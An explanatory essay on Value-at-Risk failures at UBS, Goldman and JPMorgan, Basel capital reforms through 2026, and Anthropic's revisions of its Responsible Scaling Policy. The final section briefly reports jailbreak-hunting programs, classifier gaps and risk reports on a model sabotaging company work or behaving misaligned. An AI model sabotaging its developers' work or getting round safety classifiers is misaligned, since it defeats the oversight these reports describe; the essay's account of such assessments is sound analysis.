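The years before the crisis were just as misleading for mortgages. In *Risk Mismanagement*, a *New York Times* article, Nocera (2009) reported that banks generally calculated VaR from about two years of data. In early 2007, those were the last two years of the housing boom. A longer window helped less than one might expect. UBS used five years, or about 1,250 trading days, so its 99% VaR was roughly the twelfth-largest loss in the window and still depended partly on the calm years until about a dozen crisis days had entered the data. UBS acknowledged that its model was slow to react when volatility rose.

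Fat tails explain only a small part of the rise in exceptions. If returns follow the Student's t distribution above and a bank wrongly assumes they are normal, it will have about four exceptions a year instead of 2.5. For it to have 50, volatility has to rise far above the model's estimate. Fat tails have a much larger effect on the size of the worst losses than on the number of exceptions.

VaR also assumes that the bank can sell or hedge its holdings within the period it covers, which was ten days under the capital rule. UBS kept part of its cash reserve in highly rated securities backed by mortgages, car loans and other debts, and expected to be able to sell them within a month. When buyers disappeared, UBS wrote the securities down by $1.99 billion, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on the bank's losses. If selling a holding takes six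 months instead of ten days, the square-root rule makes the potential loss about 3.5 times as large. Even that figure is optimistic, because the rule assumes that one day's fall does not make another more likely, which is untrue when buyers are scarce.

UBS's largest losses came from securities that hardly appeared in its VaR. The bank pooled mortgage securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on the pool in layers. The top layer, called super senior, lost money only after losses had wiped out the layers beneath it. Super senior CDOs had AAA ratings and paid so little interest that they were hard to sell, so UBS kept them. By the start of the crisis it held about $50 billion of them, and it eventually wrote them down by about $21.7 billion, about half of its total write-downs of $42.8 billion.

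The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had treated these securities as "VaR neutral" and so left them out of its main internal risk reports. UBS assumed that an AAA rating meant the same for a CDO as for a government bond, although in a falling market losses can exhaust a CDO's lower layers very quickly. It also reported risk after subtracting hedges, so positions it considered fully hedged disappeared from senior managers' reports, even though some of those hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses.

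UBS's highest ten-day VaR in 2007 was 814 million Swiss francs. The square-root-of-time rule scales that to about 4 billion francs over a year, less than a fifth of what the bank lost on its super senior CDOs. Better statistics would not have closed this gap as long as the bank treated the securities as nearly riskless.

Finally, traders could exploit the fact that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the cutoff. Till Guldimann, who had led the team that developed VaR at JPMorgan, told Nocera that banks began paying managers for making profits with a low VaR. Managers responded by taking positions that usually made small gains but very occasionally lost a very large amount, such as selling insurance against a company's default.

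Suppose a position gains $100,000 on 99.8% of days and loses $40 million on the other 0.2%. Its 99% VaR is zero, because losses occur on fewer than 1% of days. In about 60% of years the large loss never happens, and the manager appears to have made $25 million without taking any risk. The manager can achieve this without a change to the VaR model, which JPMorgan's traders needed in 2012.

### When many firms have the same limit

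All of these faults can occur at a single bank. Another fault appears only when many firms manage risk the same way, because their trades then affect the volatility they are measuring.

Suppose ten banks each hold the $100 million portfolio from the earlier examples, with daily volatility of 1% and a VaR limit of $2.33 million. If volatility rises to 1.5%, each bank must sell a third of its holdings to stay within its limit, and together they sell $333 million. If the sales push volatility up to 2%, each bank may hold only $50 million, so together they must sell another $167 million. The rule is sensible for each bank, but it makes them all sell into a falling market. In quiet times, low volatility reduces VaR, so the limits allow the banks to buy more, and their buying supports prices.

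Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin called this endogenous risk, meaning risk that people create by reacting to it, in a 2003 paper of that name. They compared it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed on its opening day in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and because they all felt the same movement, they fell into step and made the bridge sway more. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014), by Tobias Adrian and Shin, found evidence of this behavior in the accounts of large financial firms, which borrowed less relative to their own funds when VaR per dollar of assets rose and more when it fell.

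Hedge funds had a similar experience in the week before Viniar's remark. Khandani and Lo, in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, describe losses of 5% to 30% that month at some of the most consistently profitable funds that traded stocks by computer model. They thought the rapid sale of one or more large portfolios had caused losses at funds with similar holdings, which led those funds to sell too. Prices partly recovered on August 10, which suggests that forced selling had driven much of the fall. Few of these funds were subject to bank capital rules, so similar models and borrowing were enough to cause forced selling without a regulator's involvement.

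The feedback between volatility and selling strengthens Jorion's case for capital requirements that change smoothly, because a VaR that responds quickly to volatility makes all the banks sell sooner and at the same time. UBS's slow five-year window forecast risk poorly, but there would probably have been fewer forced sales if banks across the market had used slow models.

### How much of the blame VaR deserves

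VaR was one of several causes of the crisis, and probably not the largest. In 2007 several of the biggest Wall Street firms had around $30 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of the assets would wipe out the shareholders. Much of the borrowing was also short-term, so lenders could withdraw it within days. Nocera reported that VaR did not distinguish this debt from long-term fixed-rate loans, although only the short-term kind can disappear overnight. Even a perfect estimate of trading losses would not have protected a firm if all its lenders withdrew their money at once.

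At UBS, the Swiss regulator found several linked causes. The bank wanted to catch up with its competitors in investment banking. It lent to its own trading desks on generous terms regardless of how risky or hard to sell their investments were, so the desks could profit from holding securities that paid very little. It had no firm limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007. Its own analysts published warnings about the subprime market, but the desks still asked for higher risk limits that year, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary of the bank's report to its shareholders. The regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to increase their bonuses.

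UBS might have lost billions with any risk measure, but VaR made it easier to buy the super senior CDOs. They added almost nothing to VaR, so they needed little capital, stayed out of the main reports and did not use up the desks' limits. A cap on the dollars invested in them would have stopped the purchases, but most of the business lines involved had no such cap. In this respect VaR did more harm than a measure that everybody ignored, because the low figure let the purchases pass the bank's own controls. Taleb had complained in 1997 that VaR would give bankers an alibi, which is close to what happened, except that the people at UBS seem to have believed the figure themselves.

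Gregg Berman of RiskMetrics, the firm that had promoted VaR, told Nocera that the crisis was a failure of management rather than of mathematics. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, said that risk measures had been rising for two years before the crisis and that firms had taken more risk instead of less. If Brown was right, part of the failure lay in how executives responded to the warning. Risk managers did not bring in profits and had less influence than traders, and a firm that pulled back early would have lost business to its rivals.

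### Goldman's ten losing days

Goldman did act on a warning. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money on ten days in a row. Viniar told Nocera that the amounts were small, but the bank compared every business's daily profit or loss with what its risk models implied, and by the tenth day he and his colleagues wanted to discuss the difference. About 15 people, including risk managers and the heads of trading desks, spent three hours going through every position. They looked at VaR and other models and discussed their own sense of the market. They decided to reduce the risk, and Goldman sold or hedged its mortgage securities. In the summer of 2007 it avoided the losses that hit Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and others.

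Ten losing days in a row are weaker statistical evidence than they sound. If gains and losses were equally likely and independent, a single desk would have such a run in about one year in nine, and a bank with dozens of desks would see several a year. A desk that made money on most days would have one much less often. But the first response was only a meeting, which would have wasted little time if the losses were just bad luck. The expensive decision to sell came after people had looked at the positions themselves.

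The story comes from Goldman's own finance chief, who talked about 25-standard-deviation moves eight months after that meeting. The same firm's risk figures helped it in one business and failed badly in another. Goldman also struggled to borrow in 2008 and had to become a bank holding company, which gave it closer ties to the Federal Reserve. Its experience shows that a bank could get useful information from VaR by comparing it with results every day and asking about any mismatch, but not that VaR would have saved a bank that used it only to check that desks were within their limits.

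### Why banks kept it

Most of the specialists Nocera interviewed agreed with much of Taleb's criticism and still wanted to keep VaR. Before VaR, Guldimann had no good way to decide whether a trader who had reached a limit should get a higher one, so he asked colleagues whether the trader was any good. With VaR, he could compare each trader's profits with the risk taken to earn them. Others cared more about changes in the figure than its level. Viniar described a mortgage trade whose VaR rose from $1 million to $6 million in a week. Both numbers may have been wrong, but he could see from the increase that the risk had changed. Brown found VaR useful even when it failed, because a run of exceptions meant that either the model or the market needed attention.

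Danielsson has criticized these models for years, but *What are risk models good for?* similarly accepts them for some uses and rejects them for others. If three traders hold similar positions and one trader's VaR suddenly jumps, a manager should find out why. He considers the models mostly useless for deciding how a bank should divide its capital among asset types, because they miss the rare events that determine the result. Regulators can use them to check that a bank manages its daily risk properly, but not to judge whether it is healthy. He thinks it is dangerous to use them to steer the whole financial system, because an inaccurate signal could lead the authorities to increase risk when they mean to reduce it.

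Stress tests, the obvious alternative to VaR, had not done well either. They estimate losses in an imagined crisis, and they were the main tool of UBS's top executives. The Swiss regulator found the bank's scenarios far too optimistic. UBS had considered harsher assumptions but rejected them as unrealistic. Taleb recommended listing possible crises, but this still depends on someone being willing to include the right one. After 2008 UBS relied more on stress tests and less on VaR, but it kept both.

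VaR was also popular for a less respectable reason. Nocera argued that executives found it convenient during the boom to have a risk figure that excluded extreme events. That reason disappeared with the boom, but banks still needed to compare trading desks and set limits.

### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

The Basel Committee kept internal models but changed what banks had to calculate. In 2009 it added stressed VaR, which is the ten-day 99% VaR of a bank's current holdings, calculated with data from a year of severe losses, such as 2008, instead of recent data. Banks had to hold capital against both figures, each with its own multiplier of at least three. European banks began doing so at the end of 2011 and American banks in 2013.

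For the $100 million portfolio, the original charge was about $22 million. If volatility in the stress year was three times as high, stressed VaR is about $22 million, and the charge adds three times that amount, or $66 million, for a total of $88 million. The added charge corrects for calm data windows because it does not shrink when markets are quiet. It also weakens the feedback problem, since much of the total charge no longer rises in a crisis. However, it still depends on the next crisis resembling a past one.

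In January 2016 the Committee agreed to replace both figures with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, as part of new rules known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. The choice of 97.5% kept the new measure close to the old one in normal conditions. With normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of σ:

- 99% VaR = 2.326σ
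- 97.5% expected shortfall = φ(1.960) ÷ 0.025 × σ = 0.0584 ÷ 0.025 × σ = 2.338σ

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and 1.960 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the worst 2.5% of days. The two measures differ by only half a percent. With fatter tails, the gap widens even if the standard deviation stays the same:

| Distribution of daily returns | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall | Difference |
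|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $2.33 million | $2.34 million | 0.5% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | $2.65 million | $2.82 million | 7% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (fatter tails) | $2.62 million | $2.91 million | 11% |

Between the last two rows, the extreme losses get worse, but VaR falls slightly while expected shortfall rises. The two measures differ much more for the position that gains $100,000 on most days and occasionally loses $40 million. Its VaR is zero, but its expected shortfall is about $3.1 million, so a manager measured by expected shortfall can no longer hide the risk by keeping the probability of the loss below 1%.

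Expected shortfall captures the $40 million loss only if the bank's data include it. There is a 37% chance that two years of data contain no such loss, and expected shortfall is then also zero. A bank that treated super senior CDOs as nearly riskless would have reported a low expected shortfall for them too. The Committee therefore added other protections. Banks must assume that exiting a position takes 10 to 120 days, depending on its type, and must hold extra capital where too few real prices exist to support a model.

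The Committee's new rules set capital using expected shortfall, which includes large losses, but still backtest the model using VaR because it is easier to check. Supervisors can count how often losses exceed VaR, while expected shortfall is an average over about six days a year, and a single enormous loss can dominate it.

### The rules in late 2026

Ten years after the Committee agreed on expected shortfall, the largest financial centers have still not put it fully into effect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) gives the history. The Committee revised the rules in 2019 and set a start date of January 2022, which it moved to 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan went ahead, but the EU postponed its start twice, to January 2027, mainly because the United States had not acted and European banks feared a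 disadvantage.

The EU will also start with softer rules, which last until the end of 2029. A bank whose capital requirement would rise can apply a multiplier to offset the increase. Banks will need fewer real prices before they can model a risk, which relaxes one of the protections against illiquid assets. The Commission has also suspended the consequences of failing a test that compares a model's results with a desk's actual profits and losses, because desks sometimes failed it for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. The Commission was still working on permanent changes in December, when *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop a discount for banks using the standard method.

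Britain plans to introduce the new standard method in 2027, but its regulator has delayed the internal-model part until January 2028, according to IFR, a financial news service. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Until the new rules take effect, large banks in all three places continue to calculate capital from VaR and stressed VaR.

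Many banks may never use expected shortfall to set their capital. In 1996 internal models usually reduced a bank's capital charge, but the new rules make models harder to qualify for and less rewarding. UBS and Bank of Montreal, which are already subject to the new rules, both chose the standard method (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's temporary concessions had changed few minds by October. Risk managers expected even permanent reforms to increase the use of models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

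## JPMorgan's 2012 losses: meeting a limit by changing the measure

In January 2012, an office of JPMorgan broke its VaR limit while building up a huge position in credit derivatives. The bank raised the limit for a few days and then adopted a new model that halved the reported VaR. By the end of the year the position had lost at least $6.2 billion. Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations. JPMorgan Chase published its own task force's report in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which drew on the bank's internal emails, that March.

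### The position

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio began as insurance that would gain value when companies got into trouble and the bank's loans lost value. By 2012 it held large bets both for and against companies repaying their debts. Bruno Iksil, the trader who built it, became known as the London Whale because his trades were big enough to move the market.

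In December 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base a bank's capital requirement. Selling the existing positions would have meant losses, so the traders bought new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March.

### The limit and the new model

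JPMorgan set the office a one-day VaR limit of $95 million. In mid-January the office exceeded that limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. On January 23 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved temporary limits of $105 million for the office and $140 million for the bank until the end of the month. The request for approval mentioned that a new VaR model was nearly ready and would cut the office's VaR by 44%.

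By January 27 the office's VaR had reached $132 million, far above even the raised limit. At the end of the month JPMorgan switched to the new model, which showed $66 million for the same positions. On April 13 the bank told investors that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter, without mentioning that the model had changed. On May 10 it announced a $2 billion loss and went back to the old model, which gave very different figures, as Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) reported.

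| One-day 95% VaR of the Chief Investment Office | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2012 | $66 million | $132 million |
| Average, first quarter of 2012 | $67 million | $129 million |
| End of the first quarter | Not reported | $186 million |

A limit of $95 million under the new model allowed about as much risk as one of $190 million under the old model. If the two models still differed by a factor of two at the end of March, the office was just within its limit while taking nearly twice the risk the limit originally allowed.

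Part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error. The new model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 102, the correct result is 2/101, or 1.98%, but the formula gave 2/202, or 0.99%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula halved every change it processed, which halved the volatility and lowered VaR. *Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) cited the error as a warning to other companies. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR this explained, because it did not know whether the error affected every instrument.

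Nobody has shown that the error was deliberate, and work on the new model had begun in 2011, before the breaches. The traders thought the old model overstated their risk, and they may have been right. But the people waiting for the new model expected it to produce a lower VaR, so an error that lowered VaR seemed to confirm that the model worked. If the error had doubled VaR, the traders would probably have found it within a day. An organization that checks unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones will end up with a biased measure, even if all its mistakes are unintentional.

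### What the limit achieved

The limit did give an early warning. The office exceeded it while the portfolio was still growing, about ten weeks before the end of March, and news of the breach reached the chief executive within days. If JPMorgan had stopped buying then, it would probably have lost much less.

The limit did not stop the buying because a breach did not require anyone to stop. Dimon told the Senate subcommittee that exceeding a limit was supposed to start a conversation, not trigger an automatic freeze or sale, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report. That is a reasonable policy. Goldman's ten losing days in December 2006 also led only to a meeting, and the meeting led Goldman to sell. But at JPMorgan, the subcommittee found few emails, messages or calls in which anyone asked whether the trading strategy made sense. The January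 discussion was mostly about the limit and the model.

VaR was also a poor guide to the size of the loss. By the square-root-of-time rule, the old model's figure of $186 million at the end of March implies a potential loss of about $1.5 billion over the next quarter, but the portfolio lost $4.4 billion. Other traders knew about the position, and it was too large to sell without moving prices, so one bad day made the next more likely. Keeping the old model would have preserved the warning, but the forecast would still have been inaccurate.

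JPMorgan had other warnings. The office broke its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In February, a measure that regulators had recently introduced estimated that the credit portfolio should lose more than $6.3 billion in only one year in 1,000. A senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". The estimate was very close to the final loss, although one match is weak evidence that a one-in-1,000-year estimate is accurate. Even a lower estimate would have justified an urgent review of the portfolio. In its *CIO Task Force Update* of July 2012, JPMorgan Chase accepted that the office had handled and escalated the problem poorly, and that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity.

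The old model's consistency mattered more than its accuracy. Even if it overstated the office's risk, its January figures showed that the risk was rising fast, as the jump in VaR had shown for Viniar's mortgage trade at Goldman. Once JPMorgan replaced the model, the new figure could not be compared with the limit or with the previous week's VaR. A measure with an accidental error can therefore still constrain a trading desk, but it loses most of that power if the desk can have the measure replaced just as it reaches the limit. The same problem arises when AI companies revise their own thresholds.

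### Banks that understated VaR and banks that overstated it

One bank's case can't show how common this behavior is. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for it in figures reported by large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They reasoned that banks short of equity (shareholders' money) gain most from reporting a low VaR, because it reduces the capital they must hold. If these banks understate their VaR, their losses should exceed it more often afterward.

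An exception may also have an innocent cause, and the three economists split the gap between true and reported risk into two parts:

true risk − reported risk = model error + deliberate understatement

They could not observe either part directly, so they tested whether a bank's ratio of equity to assets predicted its number of exceptions in the next quarter. They compared each bank with itself over time, so that a permanently bad model would not distort the result, and controlled for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter.

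In a 2014 draft, Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, the bank had three times as many exceptions in the following quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with bigger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a summary for the World Economic Forum, concluded that banks' own risk figures are least informative when accuracy matters most.

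If a bank's returns are normally distributed and its losses exceed its reported 99% VaR three times as often as they should, that VaR is about a fifth too low. The Basel multiplier would roughly cancel the resulting reduction in required capital, but only after these exceptions have accumulated. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between lower capital requirements now and higher penalties later. A bank that urgently needs capital may accept that trade-off.

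Banks can meet a limit this way without falsifying anything, because they choose the simulation method, the length of the data window and the holding period. Less-capitalized banks tend to make less cautious choices.

Low equity and later exceptions might instead have a common cause, because a trading loss reduces equity and the same market turmoil can make a model out of date. Begley and colleagues addressed this with a feature of the Basel rules. The multiplier jumps at the fifth exception, so the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly there while the bank's underlying business does not. Banks' behavior around the jump supported the incentive explanation. This is good statistical evidence that banks respond to the saving, but it doesn't show which exceptions were deliberate. The JPMorgan emails do show what people at one bank knew when they changed a model, though not how typical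 those people were.

An earlier study, *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008), seems to point the other way. They examined the six largest Canadian banks from 1999 to 2005, using daily VaR and trading results extracted from charts in the banks' annual reports. Over 7,354 trading days, accurate 99% figures would have produced about 74 exceptions, but there were two. They estimated that the banks overstated VaR by between 19% and 79%. They attributed this to extreme caution and, as Berkowitz and O'Brien had in the United States, to banks giving too little credit for diversification.

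The two findings are compatible because one concerns the average level of VaR and the other how VaR changes when equity falls. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million and it normally reports $150 million. If it runs short of capital and reports $137 million instead, its expected number of exceptions triples, assuming normally distributed returns, even though it still overstates its risk by more than a third.

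The studies also cover different periods. The Canadian sample ended before the financial crisis. Markets had been mostly calm, and well-capitalized banks had little reason to save on capital. An exception could embarrass them and attract a supervisor's questions, while an inflated VaR cost them relatively little. During the crisis capital became scarce, which gave banks more reason to report a low VaR. Neither study supports a fixed correction, such as adding 20% to every reported figure, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on what the bank has to gain.

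JPMorgan as a whole had enough capital in 2012, but its Chief Investment Office had been told to use less and had reached its VaR limit. This gave the office's traders a similar incentive.

### Controls on changing a model

JPMorgan already had independent validation. A Model Review Group outside the Chief Investment Office had to approve the new model, and did so at the end of January. The task force found that the review was not rigorous enough and that the office had pressed for a quick decision because of the breaches. The modeler had never built a VaR model. The reviewers accepted limited backtesting and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the spreadsheets, which it never did. A separate team offers little protection if it has a week to decide and the people waiting for its answer are already over their limit. In January 2013, the Federal Reserve and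 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ordered improvements, many of which matched the task force's recommendations.

Running both models side by side would have been more useful, provided that the bank also adjusted the limit. JPMorgan had both results for January 27: $132 million from the old model and $66 million from the new one, against a limit of $95 million. If the new model shows half as much risk for the same positions, the equivalent limit is $47.5 million. The new result exceeds that by 39%, the same percentage by which the old result exceeds the old limit. The bank could then have adopted a better model without letting the traders take more risk. If it believed the old limit was too strict, it could have raised the limit openly as a separate decision. A simpler rule would be to apply the limit to the higher of the two results until somebody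 outside the trading office has explained the difference.

Disclosure to outsiders also failed in 2012. The Comptroller's office received reports of the breaches and of the new model but did not follow them up. Investors learned of the change only when the bank reversed it, although Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that companies were supposed to disclose changes to their VaR models. Since 2014, European Union law has required banks to get a supervisor's permission before making a material change to a model they use for capital. The wait for permission matters most when a bank is close to a limit, because it prevents the bank from quickly ending a breach by changing its model.

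Banks can still change their models, but a change that barely moves the VaR figure deserves less suspicion than one that halves it in the week of a breach. By April 2013, JPMorgan was on at least its fourth VaR model for the credit derivatives since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. The bank said the latest change had an insignificant effect on average VaR at its investment bank.

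Backtesting is harder to evade, and poor results still have consequences. After a run of exceptions during the tariff turmoil of spring 2025, the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan hold billions of dollars more in capital against market risk, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. But JPMorgan used the 2012 model for only about 70 trading days, too few for the Basel backtest, which needs about a year of results. Backtesting also relies on honest records of profit and loss. The London traders had been valuing their positions too favorably, and JPMorgan later cut its reported profit for the first quarter of 2012 by $459 million.

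## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Unlike JPMorgan in 2012, it publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can see what it did because of the thresholds and how it revised those thresholds as its models approached them.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model had to meet ASL-2, which included training the model not to give harmful answers and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3, for more dangerous models, required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect against non-state attackers trying to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such capable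 models would need.

Capability thresholds determined which level applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had four:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop such weapons | ASL-4 (expected) |
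| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Staff had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. The Basel Committee had placed a similar burden of proof on banks in its yellow zone, where a bank with too many exceptions had to show that its model was sound. Such a rule produces more false alarms but fewer misses.

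Other parts of the policy became less exact. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and, in one area, had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. The October 2024 version replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement to estimate future progress, and doubled the time between evaluations to six months. Anthropic also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the level it first chose was not dangerous enough to warrant them. Each change had sensible reasons, but together the changes replaced rules that outsiders could check with the company's own judgment, the opposite of the choice the Basel Committee made in 1996.

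Anthropic later listed four effects it had hoped the policy would have:

- **An internal forcing function:** staff would have to build important safeguards before the company could launch or train new models.
- **A race to the top:** other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or laws.
- **Consensus about risk:** evidence that a model had reached a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act.
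- **Later collective action:** governments would help coordinate the safeguards for the highest thresholds, which no company could provide alone.

### Activating ASL-3 without proof

Anthropic chose the CBRN-3 threshold because a model that could guide people with ordinary science degrees would greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass casualties. The company saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve by as much.

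In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models, although it could not show that they had crossed the threshold. It added classifiers but exempted trusted users from them. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways around a model's protections) and tightened its security against theft.

On May 14, while all its models were still at ASL-2, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the reasoning that the main danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak working on every request was more likely to cause this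 than theft by one of a few employees. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the same month it had to meet the standard.

After Anthropic activated ASL-3, it remained unclear whether the models were dangerous. The quick biological tests were inconclusive, which left the models in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which tests people on practical laboratory work instead of written questions. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic gives no figures for the trial and says only that the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

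Because of the delay, a trial that finds an older model gives novices little help provides little reassurance, since newer models may still be dangerous. A finding of substantial help is still good evidence of danger, because newer models can probably help novices at least as much.

Small trials are also hard to interpret. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, ten of 50 people succeed with a model and five of 50 succeed without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one trial in five even if the model made no difference. A company might reasonably add a classifier on such evidence, but a government deciding whether to impose costs on a whole industry would want stronger evidence.

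The threshold had led Anthropic to add safeguards early, but someone still had to check that they worked. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second report under its new policy, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. It raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

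### Version 3.0

By early 2026 the AI research thresholds were causing more difficulty than the biological one. On February 10 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and removed AI R&D-4.

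Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do by itself from what it recommended for the industry. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For AI that could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommended that all leading developers have security strong enough to stop most theft by states. Its own plans at that threshold were more modest, and included ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, and regular checks for misaligned behavior.

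Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. If careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful companies could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also made some promises that depend on what its competitors do.

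GovAI noted several other changes. The policy no longer contained language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It specified safeguards only for the next level of capability instead of the next two. The thresholds no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and the policy also dropped cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold.

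Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of binding rules for the higher levels. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on, and the company promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not meet it. One early goal was to launch ambitious security projects, which it had done by April. A harder goal was for its internal testers to find at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers as all the participants in its public reward program. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal with an automated system on October 6, almost three months early. This suggests that a public goal can motivate work without a threat to stop development, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

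Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These describe the models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards in place, then assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. They cover some internal models as well as public ones, which matters because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release.

The policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic therefore controls one of the conditions that make the review compulsory. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version of the report and publishes the review's findings.

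Anthropic arranged reviews before they became compulsory, and not all of them were favorable. The February report argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. A review of the August report's section on misaligned models was formally less independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

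### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months:

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic may pause even if the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
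| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Changed the AI research threshold again and limited who must receive completely unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page when the company updated it on December 2, 2026.

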